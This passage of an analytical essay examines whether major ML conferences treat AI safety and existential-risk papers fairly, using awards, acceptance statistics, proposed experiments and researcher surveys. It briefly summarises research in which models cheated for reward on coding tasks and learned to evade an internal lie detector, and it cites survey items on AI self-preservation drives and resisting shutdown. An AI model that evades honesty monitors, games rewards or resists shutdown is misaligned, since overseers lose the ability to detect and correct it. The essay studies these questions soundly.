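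The team then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the best. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that this made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Human judges also made fewer errors with debate, and their confidence better matched their accuracy.

Khan and colleagues state their concern about future systems in the second sentence of the abstract but do not mention catastrophe. The result is relevant to anyone without a medical degree who wants to check a medical chatbot's advice. ICML scheduled the paper for an oral session called "Alignment", a word that NeurIPS did not use in any of its subject labels.

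Two years later, ICML gave an honourable mention to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Mohammad Taufeeque and three colleagues. A developer might try to make a model honest by monitoring its internal activity with a lie detector and penalising any lies detected, but the model may learn to evade the detector instead. Taufeeque and colleagues studied this on programming tasks where a model could earn rewards by cheating. Some models continued to deceive openly, while others evaded detection through changes in their internal activity or behaviour. A heavy penalty worked best when combined with a strong limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point.

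In the award citation in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) write that the paper "tackles an important problem" and is useful for AI alignment, but that its talk of deception and honesty "can appear somewhat anthropomorphic". Bareis and colleagues had made the same complaint about academic writing on rogue AI. The committee recognised the paper despite this reservation. The citation mentions "alignment failures" but no catastrophe.

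ICLR's three awards in 2026 went to other subjects: how compactly a type of neural network can represent certain concepts, a training algorithm, and the tendency of language models to get lost in long conversations. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) praises the last paper for its relevance to real-world use. That paper would count as safety research under a broad definition, but it is about the reliability of existing systems. ICML gives separate awards for position papers, and in 2025 and 2026 these went to arguments about jobs and censorship.

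The conferences give too few awards to show whether their committees are biased for or against safety research. In 2026, ICML and ICLR together gave ten main-track awards and honourable mentions, one of them to alignment research. If the committees had drawn ten papers at random from a pool in which 6.4 percent were on safety, they would have picked no safety papers about half the time. NeurIPS gave seven awards in 2025, when its main track accepted 5,286 papers.

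The award procedures could help or hurt safety research. ICML's chairs looked for interest "beyond a niche subcommunity", which favours subjects that many people already follow. ICLR's committee members had to consult specialists close to each paper, which should help papers on unfashionable subjects. NeurIPS (2026) reports that about 70 of its roughly 85 main-track award candidates for 2026 qualified through high reviewer scores. If reviewers marked safety papers down, fewer of them would therefore be considered for awards, even if the committee was open-minded.

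Oral presentations would make a better sample. ICLR (2026) lists 224, of which about 14 would be on safety if the share were 6.4 percent. Someone could classify them all in an afternoon, although chance variation means that any total between 7 and 21 would be consistent with that share.

### Why acceptances cannot reveal a penalty

Published proceedings don't show whether papers with an existential-risk framing were accepted at the usual rate. If a conference accepts 30 percent of all submissions and 300 papers with this framing, their acceptance rate is the same as the overall rate if 1,000 were submitted, but only half of it if 2,000 were. Safety papers could therefore have multiplied between 2020 and 2025 while reviewers held them to a higher standard, provided that submissions grew even faster.

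If reviewers demand more of papers framed around existential risk, those they accept should be better than average. Citations offer an indirect test. ETO found that AI safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But papers on popular subjects also attract more citations, and ETO's figures cover all kinds of publication, not just these conferences. Citations are also a poor measure of the standard reviewers applied, since they did not correlate with review scores among the accepted papers that Cortes and Lawrence studied.

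A direct comparison requires the rejected papers, which ICLR keeps online. Sun and colleagues report that its public archive holds more than 100,000 reviews. A research team could ask readers who don't know the decisions to mark which safety submissions have an existential-risk framing in their introductions. The readers should see each paper as first submitted, because authors may soften the framing during the discussion. The team could then compare acceptance rates for papers with and without that framing, and check the reviews for objections to the motivation.

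The comparison would need a great many papers. Suppose ICLR accepts 31 percent of safety papers without the framing and 26 percent of those with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number of papers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With 0.31 and 0.26, the bracket is 0.4063 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 1,280. This is more than the 560 needed to compare framed papers with a conference's overall acceptance rate, because here the rate for the comparison group is also an estimate from a sample.

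ICLR may have barely enough submissions to detect a small acceptance penalty for existential-risk framing. If safety papers made up the same share of ICLR as of Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, ICLR accepted about 320 of them from 2020 to 2025. At a 26 percent acceptance rate, that implies about 1,230 submissions, which would be slightly too few even if all of them had the framing. The much larger 2026 conference could roughly double the number. Detecting a larger penalty, such as a fall in the acceptance rate from 31 to 21 percent, would take only about 300 papers in each group.

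A larger sample would not solve the other difficulties. Authors who mention extinction may work on different topics from those who don't, and reviewers may prefer some topics. Authors who mention extinction may also write conceptual papers more often, and these are harder to get into a main track whatever their subject. The team could match papers on topic and type, but matching on the authors' reputation is harder. Reputation may matter because many authors post drafts online under their own names, and a reviewer who recognises a famous laboratory may be more generous.

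If researchers who frame their papers around existential risk become discouraged and withdraw them more often than others do, comparing only papers that reached a decision would understate the penalty for that framing.

Some papers never reach the archive. Authors who expect a hostile reception may submit elsewhere or remove the existential-risk framing before submitting. Those who keep it may be unusually confident in their results, and their papers may do well for that reason. The acceptance rate could then look fair even if the expected hostility strongly deterred other authors from submitting such work.

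### One paper with several introductions

A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would take real technical papers that reviewers had not seen and write several versions of each abstract and introduction. One version of the shutdown paper might say that future systems could escape human control, and another that a company needs to be able to stop a faulty customer service agent. The method, results and length would be identical. Each reviewer would get one version of a paper at random, without knowing what the experiment was about.

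Because both groups would score the same papers, differences in quality, topic and authorship would cancel out. If each review came from a different reviewer, and reviewers varied in harshness and opinion as much as Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS in 2014, detecting a difference of half a point on the 2014 scale would take about 95 reviews of each kind of introduction. Detecting a quarter of a point would take about 380 of each, still far fewer than the comparison of acceptance rates would need.

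The experimenters would need a third version of the introduction to interpret the result. A claim about human extinction goes further beyond the paper's experiments than a claim about customer service, so it might score lower only because it is more speculative. The third introduction should therefore be equally speculative but hopeful, for example by suggesting that the method might one day help AI systems cure most diseases. If reviewers marked both speculative versions down equally, they would be objecting to speculation, whereas a lower score for the extinction version alone would suggest that they object to its subject.

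Separate scores for soundness and significance would help too. The proofs and experiments would be the same in every version, so mentioning extinction should not lower a reviewer's score for soundness. A lower score for significance would be easier to defend, because reviewers are told to judge whether the problem is important.

Running this experiment at a real conference would be awkward, since a paper could be rejected because of the introduction it was given. Volunteer reviewers could assess the papers outside the normal process, though they might take less care if their scores didn't affect acceptance. Alternatively, authors could agree to let the conference collect extra reviews of an altered version of their paper and disregard those reviews in its decision.

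The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021 came close to this design, because two committees judged the same papers. But both committees read the same introduction to each paper, so the results cannot show whether a different introduction would have changed the decision. The counts of safety papers cannot show this either, because none of the teams that made them varied a paper's framing or compared accepted papers with rejected ones.

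## What researchers say in surveys, interviews and first-hand accounts

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a supporter of work on AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who responded called the argument valid, and 58 called it invalid. At least 18 must therefore have said both, apparently because they were still making up their minds as they talked.

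The interviewees resemble the people who review for the conferences. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations. PhD students were the largest group. About three-quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of those who called the argument valid had never heard of alignment.

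Those who rejected the argument often expected normal AI development to solve the problem, or tests to catch a faulty system before release. Some replied that people's goals conflict too, and that society copes. Gates also asked whether a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is a version of Omohundro's AI drives. Interviewees usually answered that designers would not choose an objective with that effect, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen interviewees worried more about people misusing AI.

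These objections are more specific than "too speculative", which was reportedly the verdict on the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. That paper also includes a response to the objection about testing. A reviewer would have had that response in front of them, though an interviewee might not have known about it.

Five or six months later, 51 percent of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures rely on participants' memory of what they used to think, and Gates had no comparison group. The format also favoured persuasion. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes that centred on arguments for the risk. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) lists friendliness among the qualities that help an interviewer.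 A reviewer reading an anonymous paper has no such conversation with its author.

Even after these conversations, few people wanted to change their work. Gates asked 55 people about doing alignment research, and 13 were potentially interested. The share among everyone Gates spoke to was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

### Which introductions researchers liked

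Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, asked randomly chosen researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021 to rate introductory material on AI safety. Raters scored each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Each item had 28 to 30 raters, according to the discussion of the study.

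A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt was rated highest, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith were rated lowest. In their comments, raters said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted evidence and the views of AI researchers.

Steinhardt's posts are a poor test of whether researchers will listen to an argument about catastrophe if someone from their own field makes it, because only part of the last post explains the risk. One reader of the study pointed out that an article that wasn't about AI risk at all could have won. Cotra and Carlsmith wrote about existential risk much more directly, so their low ratings could reflect what they argued as much as how they argued it.

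Gates's 48-minute talk deals with alignment and existential risk throughout, and Gates is not an AI researcher, yet the raters put it near the top. The talk was about the interviews, so it dealt with objections that people like the raters had made. The raters knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them, but Gates doubts that this mattered much, since they seemed happy to criticise.

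Another reader suggested showing people the same essays with the authors' names swapped, which would help separate the effect of status from that of content. An argument that persuades people because a famous researcher signed it should lose that advantage in anonymous review.

### More than 100 conversations

Marius Hobbhahn had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety while studying in Tübingen, mostly with PhD students. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), he writes that most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. They took him less seriously if he began with existential risk, and were more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network does what it does. Many of the conversations still reached existential risk after about half an hour.

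Hobbhahn finds this reaction understandable. When people tell him that overuse of fertiliser will cause human extinction, he is sceptical too, mostly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. A paper that mentions extinction in its first sentence but never explains how it would happen is likely to make reviewers sceptical in the same way, and they can't ask about it in a half-hour conversation.

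Many of the academics wanted to know how they could contribute, but they were often keener to make their existing research sound like AI safety than to change it. Hobbhahn admits that he once did this himself. Because researchers can add a safety motive to a paper as well as remove one, the growing number of papers that mention safety may partly reflect new introductions to the same research.

In his experience, postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, but he spoke to only a handful of professors and warns against reading much into this. Similarly, *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research than others. This could affect which papers are accepted, because area chairs tend to be more senior than reviewers. The chair's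 veto that The Violet Hour describes is consistent with this, but it is a single second-hand story.

Hobbhahn was recalling several years of conversations and gives no tally of reactions. He thinks academics became easier to talk to over that time, but acknowledges that he may simply have got better at explaining.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, and ten (about 9 percent) worked on AI safety. The results are in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), where "P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

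| Statement | All who agreed | Average, academics | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
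| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |

If everyone answered the first two questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a reviewer might welcome work on shutdown and still want the paper's opening paragraph toned down.

Academics and safety researchers differed little on whether AI systems would develop a drive for self-preservation, the point on which LeCun had disagreed with Omohundro. They differed far more on whether people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the exact averages are unreliable, but the gap on the second question is very large.

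Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since someone who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to learn its terms.

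Field also gave each respondent one of four texts at random, including a passage by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents' opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics merely lack information. But a short passage provides little information, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

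Some respondents had read a text and explained why its argument did not convince them. One wrote that it had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, as if transistors could keep shrinking for ever.

### What researchers worry about most

In a survey from the summer of 2024, about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from 4,260 responses by researchers in 92 countries. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 11 percent. Researchers who named another worry, such as misinformation, may also take extinction seriously. Still, most reviewers of a paper on loss of control are probably more worried about a different problem.

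Opinion may have moved since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. People can hold that view because they worry about jobs or the power of a few companies, so the result is not direct evidence that they would support a paper about extinction.

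### Universities and AI companies

In August and September 2025, Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that could automate AI research and the intelligence explosion that might follow. They recruited eight of the 25 through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. Their paper, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), reports that all the participants from leading AI companies described regular discussion of the subject at work, encouraged by their superiors, and that participants from universities often had not given it much thought.

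Some researchers thought it was risky to bring up existential risk from AI at a university. A PhD student said that one could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher, speaking from outside academia, had the impression that academics avoid the topic for fear of losing funding. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Such scepticism would work against any ambitious claim, including an optimistic one.

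The companies' views are also subject to bias. Participants noted that people who strongly believe in rapid progress often leave universities to join them, and sceptics added that companies answering to investors have a reason to exaggerate. Reviewers come from both universities and companies, so a paper's reception may depend partly on how many of its reviewers work in industry.

Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people and asked about an intelligence explosion rather than extinction. The fear of ridicule may also have been out of date, or may never have applied to workshops. ICLR hosted its workshop on recursive self-improvement within a year of the interviews.

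### Authors, reviewers and organisers

A commenter called ZY, replying to Hobbhahn around 2024, reported seeing a "significant increase" in submissions on existential risk while reviewing for a recent conference. ZY did not name the conference or say how the papers fared, but seemed to welcome the change. ZY added that colleagues who care about safety mostly work on existing misuse, such as fake pornography of real people, and would find it hard to drop that for a more distant danger.

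Collin, another commenter on the same post, wrote in 2022 that it was easier to get academics to sympathize with safety than most people on the forum believed. Collin thought the main obstacle was that academics expected powerful AI to be a long way off, and that recent progress was already changing this. Hobbhahn likewise found that academics who took safety seriously tended to expect AI to transform society soon. If this is right, reviewers should have become more receptive as models improved, even if papers were written the same way.

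An alignment researcher who attended ICML and NeurIPS called the experience very helpful, and defended peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly written and of a minimum quality. The defence applied only to subjects that people in the field already care about, and interpretability was becoming one of them. Someone writing about a less familiar danger could agree and still expect worse reviews.

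Rejected authors have an interest in blaming reviewers, and accepted authors rarely post to say that their reviews were fair. Public complaints will therefore outnumber public thanks even if most reviewers do their job well. Alexander Turner's criticism is different because he had no rejection to explain away. He turned against his own paper, which NeurIPS had accepted as a spotlight.

### A comparison from economics

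The clearest first-hand account of a hostile reception comes from economics and concerns journals rather than conferences. In a 2025 post, one of the two economists who wrote a paper on existential risk and growth describes friendly seminar audiences, followed by seven rejections without review.

Another journal then sent the paper to two referees, who also rejected it. They objected that the probabilities of catastrophe were subjective and lacked empirical support, that the definition of alignment was too abstract to act on, and that the paper treated an AI takeover as irreversible. The economist replied that the probabilities can't be measured from past cases, because humanity has never lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He added that the main argument does not depend on a particular probability, because in most of the cases in the paper even a very small chance of extinction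 justifies spending more to prevent it.

That is a good answer to the demand for data, but referees could still fairly ask how small the probability could be before the conclusion failed. The economist also believes that the idea of extinction frightens editors. The rejections don't establish this, because the one journal he names said the topic was outside its scope, and he says himself that journals prefer empirical studies on any subject.

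He admits to being "sour and frustrated". A reader who responded to the post had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish on surviving a nuclear winter. This suggests that some editors dislike speculative work on catastrophes in general, not only on AI.

The contrast between seminars and journals is the most useful part for understanding NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A seminar audience can be interested in a talk without giving anything up, but an editor who accepts a paper gives it space that another paper could have had. Economics journals can also reject a paper on an editor's judgement alone, whereas a main-track submission to the three conferences normally gets several reviews, so seven such rejections would be much less likely there.

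### From opinions to reviews

None of these studies asked people to decide whether to accept a paper. The rating study came closest, but it asked raters how much they liked some essays and a talk, and none of the conferences uses liking as a criterion. Reviewers can also score a paper on whether its method works and its experiments support its claims, regardless of whether they believe in the danger.

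Survey answers also take less effort than peer reviews, in which reviewers have to give reasons and authors can answer them. Tom Dietterich, who helped organise the first Reliable Machine Learning workshop, told Scientific American that he doubted whether most respondents to such surveys were "performing a careful risk analysis" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

The people who respond may also be unusual. Mitchell, another researcher quoted by Scientific American, ignored an invitation to a survey of this kind and suspects that respondents are disproportionately junior or keen to be heard. Junior researchers also seem more sympathetic to alignment, so surveys may make the research community look more sympathetic than its area chairs are. Field's 77 percent is about 85 people, out of the 1,090 who got the email.

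Researchers' private opinions closely match the published criticism in substance. The raters complained about speculation and missing evidence, as Bareis and colleagues do about academic papers. The interviewees who worried more about misuse had a concern that several ICML position papers also prioritize. Researchers' reviews evidently gave their real objections.

The accounts are harsher in tone than the public record. People use the word "crackpot" to describe what colleagues might say over lunch, while ICML's awards committee complained only mildly about anthropomorphic language. ICLR reviewers know that anyone can read their reviews, so they have reason to keep contempt out of them, and a polite review may hide a low opinion of the subject.

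The accounts also suggest a greater career risk than the conferences' known decisions do. By the time the PhD student spoke of derision in 2025, ICML had accepted the paper on gradual disempowerment. The derision could still be real, because a conference can accept a paper on a topic that the author's department finds embarrassing. A student who expects ridicule from a supervisor may never submit the paper, even if reviewers would have judged it fairly.
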